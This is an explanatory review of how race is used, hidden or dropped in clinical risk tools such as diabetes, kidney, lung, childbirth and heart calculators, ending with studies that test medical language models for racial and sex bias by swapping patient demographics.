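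The race-blind model underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for white people. About 2% of the Asian people it put at 1% risk had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of the white people it put at 2% risk. If doctors tested everyone the model put above 1.5%, some Asian people would wrongly go without a test and some white people would have an unnecessary one.

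These errors persisted when Coots and colleagues added family history, waist size, income, health insurance, food security and several other inputs to the race-blind model. Adding race largely removed them.

Established diabetes calculators have similar problems. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) applied three of them to survey data on 9,987 Black and white adults and compared the predictions with national diabetes rates. The Framingham score, based on a population that was 99% white, predicted that 7% of white people and 6% of Black people in the 1999–2000 survey would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures for those years were 5% and 8%. Age may explain some of the error for Black people, since the Black participants were about five years younger on average and the national rates were age-adjusted.

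A calculator that uses race can still be badly calibrated. The ARIC model includes race, but it predicted 2.3 times as much diabetes as occurred among white people and 1.2 times as much among Black people. Cronjé and colleagues did not refit any of the calculators without race, so their study cannot show how much race contributed to these results.

### Why better predictions may help patients only slightly

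Coots and colleagues found that correcting large errors in people's estimated risk had a surprisingly small health benefit in diabetes screening.

To measure it, they assumed that a test costs $100, including the patient's time, and that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times as much, or $7,000. A test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. Someone with a 1.6% risk can expect $112 of benefit from a $100 test, so wrongly ruling out the test costs them only $12. Someone with a 10% risk would lose $600 by missing the test, but is so far above the cut-off that both models recommend it.

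More accurate predictions therefore help only people whose estimated risk moves across the cut-off, and most of these people have little to gain or lose. In the diabetes data, 84% of Asian people and at least 93% of every other group got the same recommendation with or without race. Race adjustment was worth about $1.50 per person on average. It was worth almost $8 for Asian people and $1.60 for white people, who avoided some unnecessary tests. Black and Hispanic people gained about five cents or less, even though the race-blind model underestimated their risk.

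*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of treating or scanning one person who has the disease or will get it.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
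| People who get the same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the race-blind model per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra benefit from using race per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

These gains are small per person but can add up. If 50 million adults used the heart disease calculator, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 would be equivalent to 10,000 more people getting treatment they needed.

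The researchers assumed, without testing, that the race-adjusted calculators are correct, so the figures estimate the benefit of accurate race adjustment. They could not refit the calculators, so they created race-blind versions by averaging the predictions a person would get as a member of each racial group. A race-blind model built from scratch with better inputs might come closer to the race-adjusted one.

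Removing race from a model can change many decisions. In the advanced breast cancer model, it would change the risk category of at least a third of Black women, because many of their estimates are near the cut-off and including race shifts those estimates considerably.

In other cases, many decisions change but patients gain almost nothing. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, to help doctors decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. Its developers replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The new version came closer to detecting infections equally often in Black children and other children. It changed the catheter recommendation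 for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others, but the expected benefit to patients, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.950 with both versions. Anderson and colleagues based this measure on what insurers or families would pay for each outcome, so it may undercount the distress that a catheter causes a small child.

### When care is scarce

The argument that gains are small depends on setting the cut-off where benefits and drawbacks balance. When there is not enough care for everyone, the cut-off is higher, and people just below it may lose a lot.

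In the diabetes study, Coots and colleagues considered a case where the country could afford to test only the half of adults at highest risk, which would raise the cut-off to about 6%. A person with a 6% risk loses $320 by missing a test, so errors in ranking people matter more. Race adjustment would then benefit minority groups roughly ten times as much as before. In their study of three diseases, if only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could get statins, using race would add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 Black people to a baseline of 533. For breast cancer, the gains stayed small even when resources were scarce.

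Using race is also harder to justify when resources are scarce, because giving something to one person means denying it to another. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes "polar" predictions, where everyone wants to be at the same end of the scale, from those that help patients choose what suits them. A prediction that decides who gets a donor organ is polar, while one that helps a patient decide whether to take a statin is not. Paulus and Kent think much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from treating the second kind of decision like the first.

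Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, make scarcity part of a broader way of sorting disputes about health algorithms. They reviewed seven algorithms, including formulas for kidney function and childbirth, and found four main complaints:

- The algorithm uses race, or fails to use it.
- It recommends care for a larger share of one group than of another.
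- It makes mistakes more often for one group.
- It has label bias.

They agree with Corbett-Davies and Goel that when care is not scarce, unequal decisions and unequal error rates are poor measures of fairness. In their example of lung cancer screening, lowering the scan rate for Black people to match the rate for white people would deny some Black people a scan worth having.

Coots and colleagues recommend first checking the recorded outcome for label bias and then estimating how each version of an algorithm would affect patients. This seems sensible, but the result depends on which effects the developer counts. Their estimates for diabetes, for example, leave out any stigma from using race, which they describe as an open concern.

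### Manski's case for using race

The economist Charles Manski has made the most general argument for including race. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), he concludes that removing race would harm patients of all races.

He assumes that a doctor wants the best outcome for each patient, that she knows how likely the disease is for every combination of traits she can observe, and that one patient's care doesn't affect another's. Her best policy is then to group patients who share all the traits she can observe and give each group the care that suits it best. If she observes one more trait, she can divide the groups further. This cannot make patients worse off on average, because she could still give the smaller groups the same care. It makes them better off on average if the smaller groups need different care.

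For example, suppose 100 patients have the same age and weight, but half have a 2% risk of diabetes and half have a 1% risk. If the doctor can't tell them apart, she must treat each patient as having a 1.5% risk, so on the earlier assumptions about costs she should test everyone. Testing gains a net $40 for each person in the higher-risk half and loses a net $30 for each person in the lower-risk half, for a total gain of $500. If race shows which half a patient belongs to, she can test only the higher-risk half, and the total gain is $2,000.

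Manski uses this argument to answer four objections:

- Race is a social category, not a biological one. He replies that this doesn't matter for prediction. Doctors ask whether a woman's mother had breast cancer without knowing how much of the added risk comes from shared genes and how much from a shared environment. He repeats the point in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025).
- Nobody has shown that race causes the disease. He replies that a prediction needs only a statistical association.
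- Using race makes health inequality worse. He replies that this is unfounded if doctors do what is best for each patient.
- Many people find it offensive. He thinks their fears are understandable given American history, but that giving up accurate predictions would be a serious mistake.

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) later extended the argument to efforts to prevent disease by tackling its wider causes, and reached the same conclusion. They describe race as "not a particularly special covariate", meaning that doctors should treat it like any other input that helps to predict illness.

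The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that doctors know the probabilities, but they have only estimates, and an extra input can make estimates from a small sample worse. This may be why adding race slightly reduced the net benefit for Black patients in the study of cancer recurrence. The argument also assumes that one patient's care does not affect another's, so it does not cover donor organs and other scarce treatments. His reply about inequality assumes that doctors always act in the patient's interest, which is part of what his critics doubt.

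His argument about causes is stronger, as long as the task is only to predict. But a doctor deciding how to respond to a high risk often needs to know its cause. If Black patients' cancers return more often because they lack transport and miss appointments, a lift to the clinic may help more than another scan.

### Measuring the causes instead

Critics often reply that race only stands in for other things, such as pollution, poverty or poor care, which doctors should measure directly. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, want algorithms to consider social and environmental factors instead of using race as a proxy for biology. The review *Bias in medical AI* recommends that researchers be as precise as possible about the social and biological causes of racial differences.

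Manski largely agrees about the long term, accepting that information about patients' DNA and environments might one day make race unnecessary. The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* reports that he and Mullahy see the need for race as temporary. Two critics interviewed for the article, Jones and Cerdeña, object to using race even in the meantime, because they think doing so legitimizes the idea of race. Jones argues that when doctors use race, people take this as evidence that race is real and use it more widely.

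So the practical dispute is mostly about what to do until better measurements exist. Direct measurement is clearly better for individuals. A wealthy Black patient with excellent care gets a misleading estimate if the model uses her race as a proxy for poverty, but not if it uses her income.

Attempts to replace race with other information have had mixed results so far. UTICalc's developers replaced race with facts about the child's illness, and the new version detects about as many infections as the old one. But accounting for income, insurance and food security did not correct the diabetes model. In the colorectal cancer study, the results for family history also held up after Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance. These measures are crude. A person's income this year is a poor guide to the air she breathed as a child, and researchers may not know which causes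 to measure.

A model that isn't given patients' race may still infer it from other data, and the evidence for this goes well beyond the small study of breast MRI scans. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) describes research by Gichoya and colleagues in which software identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, sometimes almost perfectly, though nobody knows how.

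### What comparing two models leaves out

All these comparisons test predictions against recorded outcomes, so label bias could distort them. The diabetes study reduced this risk by combining blood tests with past diagnoses. If it had relied on diagnoses alone, people who rarely see a doctor would have looked healthier than they were.

The problem is more serious when the outcome is a human decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a model trained with and without race on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. The hospital had admitted 43% of the white patients, 29% of the Black patients and 25% of the Hispanic patients. Both versions predicted admission correctly 77% of the time, but adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3 percentage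 points for Black patients and 5 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 2 for white patients. When the researchers gave the groups equal weight and then shuffled the race labels, these differences nearly vanished, which suggests that the model was responding to race.

These adjustments made the predictions of need more accurate if the Black patients were less ill in ways the other inputs missed. But if staff sent home Black patients who needed a bed, the model learned to repeat those decisions. Researchers can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. They would need to know what happened to the patients who went home, such as how many soon returned seriously ill.

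The comparisons also assume that doctors follow the model's recommendation, but Anderson and colleagues note that they don't always. A doctor who sees that a calculator uses race might adjust for it again in her own judgement, or ignore the result because she distrusts it. Either response could outweigh the small average gains from race adjustment.

These studies also don't measure how patients react to being asked their race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor recalls that after a careful half-hour visit, her heart disease calculator required her to enter the patient's race as "Black, White, or other". She had to guess or ask, and feared that asking would undo the good of the visit. Coots and colleagues accept that lost trust could justify leaving race out. By their figures for diabetes, a small loss of trust would be enough to cancel the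 benefit of using race. A person with a 10% risk who stays away from screening loses $600, so the average gain of $1.50 would disappear if asking about race drove away one such person in every 400. For Asian patients, who gain the most, it would take about one in 80.

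## What happened when medical tools used race, hid it or dropped it

Comparing two versions of a model on old records gives only an estimate of how each would affect patients. Hospitals have used formulas with and without race in real care for decades, and have recently removed race from several. The consequences depend heavily on what doctors use each formula for.

### A race-blind tool that favoured white patients

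Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick out the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

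The software did not use race. It scored patients on the previous year's insurance claims, including their diagnoses, drugs and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

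This happened because the software predicted spending and the hospital treated its predictions as a measure of need. The software predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons other than lack of insurance, such as poor transport, too little time for appointments because of work or childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

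Black patients made up 12% of the hospital's patients and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, but given how ill they were, their share should have been higher still. A simple comparison of the two percentages would have missed this problem, because Black patients might have seemed to have an advantage.

How much higher is less clear. The paper's best-known estimate, 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. A hospital could not do this, because the swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be that year, which nobody knew when the software scored them.

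The researchers also trained three race-blind models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
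| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, still without using race. But the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a programme that exists partly to save money. The option in the middle row may be a reasonable compromise, since these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

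Doctors had the final say on who enrolled, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. A version that predicted a mixture of illness and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The predictions improved, but the study did not follow patients to see whether the new version got more of them into the programme or improved their health.

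### Kidney function and the transplant list

Kidney formulas used race openly. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that muscles make and kidneys remove. A high level suggests the kidneys are failing. A formula combines the creatinine level with facts such as age and sex to give an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which is lower when the kidneys work less well.

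The older formulas then raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, explain that Black Americans have more creatinine in their blood on average, and that researchers conjectured greater muscle mass was the reason. The American Medical Association's *Why eGFR-reporting change helps tackle kidney disease inequities* points out that the formulas would give different results for two people of the same age and sex with identical blood tests if only one was Black.

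Suppose a Black woman's eGFR is 18 before the adjustment, which multiplies it by 1.16 to give 20.9. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls below 20. A white woman with the same blood test could join the list now, but the Black woman could not join until her unadjusted figure fell to about 17.2. If her kidneys were losing two points of function a year, the fall from 20 to 17.2 would take about 17 months.

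A delay like this can be fatal. Coots and colleagues note that in 2021 the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and that more than half of the people waiting were expected to die or leave the list before getting one.

These figures don't settle whether the adjustment was wrong. Coots and colleagues argue that the older formulas were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that researchers had added the adjustment to make them so. Before a new formula was ready, many hospitals gave everyone the figure for white patients. This typically made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, which could lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

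Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, are less positive about the older formulas. They studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that common estimates of kidney function did not closely match direct measurements. Without the race adjustment, patients' estimates fell below 20 sooner. These findings are compatible with those of Coots and colleagues, because a formula can be right on average for a group and still be far off for many of its members. For instance, an adjustment that assumed Black patients had a lot of muscle would not have helped a Black patient who had little.

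In 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended a formula without race. Researchers published one in 2021. One way to replace race is to measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Coots and colleagues report that the resulting estimates are approximately calibrated across racial groups. Critics of race adjustment usually ask for this kind of direct measurement.

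The journalist Durham (2025) reports that the United Network for Organ Sharing prohibited transplant hospitals from using race-based eGFR in July 2022. This did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late under the old formula, so in January 2023 the network told every transplant programme to go through its list and give these patients back the waiting time they had lost.

This correction is one of the few whose effects researchers have measured in real patients. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied more than 180,000 transplant candidates, about 56,000 of them Black. More than 21,000 people had waiting time restored. The American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity* (2026) gives the median gain as 1.7 years. After the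 change, there were 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates.

The increase is modest, and other changes may have contributed to it, since it comes from comparing transplant rates before and after the policy. It is still much stronger evidence than a simulation. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also reports that rates rose both for Black patients who joined the waiting list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards.

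The study found no fall in other patients' chances of a transplant. An editorial published with it cited this as proof that fears of a zero-sum trade were mistaken. But Khazanchi told Oza that an increase in available kidneys in those years may explain the result. This seems right, because if the supply is fixed, moving one person up the queue moves someone else down.

The correction also missed many of the people it was for. To get time back, a patient needed an old blood test showing when she would have qualified. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre:

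- 109 had waiting time restored, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21 years.
- 104 did not have the necessary laboratory records.
- 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list, and 9 had died.

Patients who saw a doctor regularly had the records, while those who became ill suddenly or could not get care often did not. Khazanchi acknowledges that the policy may have slightly worsened some inequalities among Black patients. It also did nothing for people who never reached the waiting list. A kidney specialist quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* considers getting onto the list the main remaining obstacle.

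How far the correction repaired an injustice depends partly on whether the old estimates were wrong. If they were too high, the network gave patients back waiting time they were owed. If they were right on average, some Black patients got credit for a period when their kidneys worked better than those of white patients who were not yet eligible. One could still defend this, since Black Americans develop kidney failure much more often and do not get transplants at a fair rate. But Coots and colleagues think anyone who wants to give Black patients more priority for this reason should argue for it openly. Doing it through the eGFR also affects how doctors diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs.

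### Lung tests

Spirometry, a lung function test, measures how much air a person can breathe out. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, they also adjusted for race and expected lower values for Black and Asian patients.

Horsfall and colleagues trace this practice to Samuel Cartwright, a nineteenth-century plantation doctor. He found that enslaved Black people had about 20% less lung capacity than free white people and took this as evidence that they were suited to slavery. A 1974 comparison of Black and white asbestos workers found a gap of 13%, and manufacturers later built a version of this figure into their machines. Neither comparison properly accounted for poverty, malnutrition or bad air. The gap was real, but treating it as normal for Black people meant doctors could overlook lung damage caused by poor conditions.

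In an invented example of the adjustment, two men of the same age and height, one Black and one white, can each breathe out 2.6 litres. If the expected value is 4 litres for a white man and 13% lower for a Black man, the white man's result is 65% of normal and the Black man's is 75%. With a single expected value halfway between the two, both men would be at about 70%. The Black man's lungs would look worse than before and the white man's better, although neither man's breathing had changed.

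In 2023 the main American and European lung societies endorsed equations that use one set of expected values, averaged across racial groups. A worse test result helps a patient who wants treatment or compensation, but it harms one who has to prove that he is fit. The table lists estimates of the change's effects that Horsfall and colleagues collected, all of them from simulations.

| Decision | Black adults | White adults |
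|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |
| Eligibility for compensation for damaged lungs | Doubles | Falls by 25% |
| Jobs that require a lung test, such as firefighting | More people disqualified | Fewer people disqualified |

The change in transplant waits is too small to matter much to most patients. The change in compensation is large, and could correct a past injustice if employers damaged the lungs of Black workers whose test results were then classed as normal. Khazanchi has called for a remedy for past lung tests like the one for kidney patients.

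The most worrying possible effect is on cancer surgery. Removing a lung tumour often means removing part of the lung, so surgeons hesitate to operate on people who seem to have little lung capacity to spare. In one study that Horsfall and colleagues describe, American surgeons considered hypothetical patients with lung cancer. Switching to the race-neutral equations reduced the share of Black patients they would refer for surgery from 79% to 53%. Black men already have the highest lung cancer death rate of any group of American men.

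Surgeons may decide differently for a real patient, who can have further tests. But if the result is even partly right, a change meant to help Black patients could deny some of them an operation that might cure them. It may also be that some of these patients would have done badly after surgery and that the old equations hid the danger. Neither set of equations can settle this, because comparing a patient's lungs with other people's does not show how well the patient would live with part of a lung removed.

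The same applies to firefighting. A fire service needs to know whether an applicant can do the work, and a percentage of normal is only a proxy for that. Doctors and employers chose their cut-offs when the expected values took race into account. Changing those values without reconsidering the cut-offs seems likely to produce some bad decisions, whichever equations are better.

### Birth after a caesarean

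A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between having another and attempting a vaginal birth. A successful vaginal birth means a faster recovery, less risk of infection and heavy bleeding, and fewer problems in later pregnancies. A failed attempt ends in a caesarean, with a higher risk of complications than a planned one. So the decision depends partly on how likely the attempt is to succeed.

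For years American doctors could estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean with a calculator that used her age, weight relative to height, previous births, the reason for the caesarean, and her race or ethnicity. With everything else the same, it gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success than white women. This matched the data, in which their attempts had succeeded less often. Coots and colleagues think race was probably a proxy for factors the calculator did not measure, such as income, education and access to care.

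Critics worried that the lower figure might lead doctors to discourage Black women from attempting a vaginal birth. For example, a doctor who encourages an attempt only when the chance of success is at least 60% would encourage a white woman whose estimate is 65%, but steer an otherwise identical Black woman with an estimate of 55% towards surgery. If she has the surgery, she loses the chance of a vaginal birth and faces the added risks of repeat surgery in any later pregnancy. If Black women's attempts had failed partly because hospitals gave them less support in labour, the calculator would lead doctors to offer them fewer options now because of poor care in the past.

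Unlike the kidney case, this one involves no rationing, so a woman can hear the estimate and still decide to try for a vaginal birth. An accurate low estimate could even help her by sparing her a long labour followed by emergency surgery. The harm comes mainly from doctors who treat the estimate as a decision or present it as a fact about her body.

Researchers have suggested that the calculator led doctors to advise women differently by race, but this remains a hypothesis, and the calculator may not have been the main problem. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* describes a New York coalition whose hospitals set out to replace the calculator and found that their doctors hardly used it, though race still often influenced the advice they gave women. The hospitals turned to changing how doctors and patients make the decision together, which removing race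 from the calculator would not have done.

A version of the calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean that leaves out race has been available since 2021, and it is about as accurate overall as the old one. However, Coots and colleagues point out that its developers did not report its accuracy for each racial group, or how often it would lead doctors to recommend attempting a vaginal birth. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether Black women's estimates are now more accurate or only higher.

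### Heart disease

The kidney and lung adjustments made Black patients look healthier, but the standard American calculator for heart disease risk, the pooled cohort equations, often made them look sicker. It gave a 40-year-old Black man who had never smoked a higher risk than a white smoker of the same age, according to an editorial discussed in the AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*. Doctors use the result to decide who should take statins, so its race adjustment tended to get Black patients more treatment.

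The pooled cohort equations had replaced older, race-blind calculators that served Black patients poorly for a different reason. The Framingham score, for instance, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients but left out heart failure, which they get more often. Coots and colleagues treat this as a form of label bias, because doctors were using one kind of heart disease as a proxy for all kinds. The pooled cohort equations added race but still left out heart failure.

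The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations also predict heart failure and leave out race. They can account for deprivation in a patient's area, and their developers report that they are well calibrated for Black patients. According to Undark, their use was uncommon before March 2026 but has been standard since.

Coots and colleagues cite one estimate that the switch would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. The old equations overestimated risk for every racial group, partly because fewer people now smoke and care has improved, so the loss to Black patients may be less serious than these figures suggest. Many of the 17 million may have been taking drugs they did not need, or may have been so close to the cut-off that treatment would have made little difference to them.

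The estimate also comes from applying both sets of equations to survey data, so it does not count actual heart attacks. PREVENT changed the outcomes, the data and the use of race together, so the 17 million cannot be attributed to removing race. Studies that changed only the use of race found that this altered very few statin decisions.

Another heart calculator, the American Heart Association's heart failure score, uses race in a way that is harder to defend. It estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital, and hospitals use it to help decide who gets intensive or specialist care. It gives Black patients a lower risk because a smaller share of the Black patients in its data died. That is surprising, because Black Americans generally have worse heart disease.

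Coots and colleagues suggest that the lower risk may reflect an unusual group of Black patients with good access to care. Patients were more likely to get into a heart ward if they had already seen a heart specialist at the same hospital, and fewer Black patients had. If the Black patients in the data were unusual in this way, their lower risk would not apply to Black patients at a hospital that mainly serves people without insurance. Using the score there could send a very ill Black patient to an ordinary ward because Black patients with better access to care had survived.

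Coots and colleagues leave open the possibility that the score is fair at some hospitals. If white patients at a particular hospital really are in more danger, they should get the beds. But a hospital would have to check that this is true of its own patients before relying on the score.

### How far removal has gone

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that include race in recent years. Progress varies a good deal by place and tool. In Philadelphia, a coalition of health systems has dropped race from its kidney, lung and childbirth tools and its guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Of the eight New York institutions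 that chose to work on lung tests, five were still at the planning stage in 2024.

The case for change has had the most support for the kidney formula, but even there, health systems have adopted the race-free version unevenly, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). Oza writes that dozens of other tools still use race, and Durham writes that many doctors and hospitals are fighting to keep them.

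Some of the delay is due more to organisation than to disagreement. Doctors may not know that race affects a result, because the adjustment happens inside a machine or a records system. The California Health Care Foundation adds that clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for these tools, which makes it hard for them to act together.

Race is easy to remove from a formula with five or six inputs, but harder to remove from AI models that learn from thousands of details in patients' records. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue that taking race out of such models is not enough, because the data still carry the effects of past bias. The care programme's software, for example, never used race, and its developers improved it by changing what it predicted.

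Evidence about how these changes affect patients is still limited. Khazanchi and colleagues measured how many people got transplants, but most of the figures for lung and heart tools are estimates of eligibility, and the surgeons were asked about hypothetical patients. According to Horsfall and colleagues, a 2024 review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race from clinical algorithms depend heavily on the clinical context, and called for researchers to rely less on simulations and more on direct observation. For lung tests, this would mean counting how many Black patients with lung cancer have surgery after a hospital switches equations, and how many of them survive.

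## Tests of medical language models that change only the patient's race or sex

A language model works from whatever a doctor or patient types, which often includes the patient's race and sex, so it has no separate race input that a hospital could delete, as it could from a formula. Researchers therefore test these models by changing the words for race and sex and checking whether the medical advice changes.

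### One case, two patients

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran this counterfactual test on 120 cases based on real emergency department records. In one, a 47-year-old man has a fever two days after a medical procedure. He has no chest pain, cough or other symptom that would point to a cause, but he once had a sudden cardiac arrest. The researchers wrote two versions of the case that differed only in whether the man was Black or white.

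They then asked for a triage level, which determines how soon staff see a patient. The levels run from 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to 5, for those who can safely wait. A team of five copies of Qwen3, a freely available model, put the white man at level 3 and the Black man at level 2.

The word "Black" may not have caused the difference, because language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of repeat runs of the same case. For caution about controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9%. So if changing the patient's race changes 9% of a model's answers, race may have had no effect.

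Researchers can allow for this noise by running each version many times. They can also make a change that shouldn't matter, as Young and Matthews did in an earlier study, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), when they replaced some patients' names with others from the same group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Researchers can also check which patient the changes favour. Random changes should favour the Black patient about as often as the white patient, so favouring one much more often suggests a real effect.

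*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that even a well-run test can show only that a label changed the model's answer, not why.

### What early chatbots got wrong

An early study, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, was more like a quiz. Four doctors wrote nine questions, mostly about supposed racial differences, and the researchers put each one five times to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Every chatbot repeated discredited ideas at least once, but the errors were of different kinds:

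- Some were false facts. All four chatbots described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, although there are none.
- The lung answers used a true figure wrongly. When the question was about a Black patient, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10–15% lower. That is close to the measured average, but an average gap is not necessarily a healthy one.
- The kidney answers mixed the two. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the old race-adjusted formula, even when the question did not mention race, and put the real difference in creatinine levels down to muscle mass, which Omiye and colleagues consider false.

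The companies have since replaced all four models. Medicine was also just starting to abandon race-adjusted lung equations, so a chatbot trained on older texts was repeating what had recently been standard practice.

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, found that GPT-4 often exaggerated real differences in how common diseases are among groups. They asked it to write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 diseases. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described were Black, and 81% were Black women. Telling it to consider how common each disease is in each group changed little. When the researchers told it to avoid bias, it described too many Black and female patients for every disease.

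They also ran a counterfactual test on 19 teaching cases, chosen so that race and sex should not affect the list of likely diagnoses. In seven of them, changing race or sex significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case was a sexually active teenager whose sore throat was caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. It ranked gonorrhoea first for the rest.

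Zack and colleagues accept that some of these associations may reflect real differences in how common infections are. But such differences would justify only a limited change. Suppose the symptoms make glandular fever eight times as likely as gonorrhoea in a white patient. If gonorrhoea were three times as common among Black teenagers, and glandular fever equally common in both groups, glandular fever would still be nearly three times as likely in a Black patient. A doctor might take gonorrhoea a little more seriously but should not put it first, so this error may have come from giving a real difference too much weight.

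Real differences in disease rates do not seem to explain the results as a whole. GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups in which it is more common. Its errors also did not always disadvantage minorities. It recommended advanced scans 9% less often for Black patients than for white patients, but in one case it rated white men most likely to be exaggerating their pain.

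GPT-4o did somewhat better than its predecessor, GPT-4, at matching the real proportions of men and women with heart conditions. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 made 90% of heart failure patients male, when the true figure is about half. GPT-4 wrote too many men for 14 of 15 heart conditions. GPT-4o did so for 11, by a smaller margin, but wrote too many women for the other four. Racial exaggeration has also persisted. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that most of the seven models it covers wrote too many Black patients with HIV, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia.

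### Labels on emergency patients

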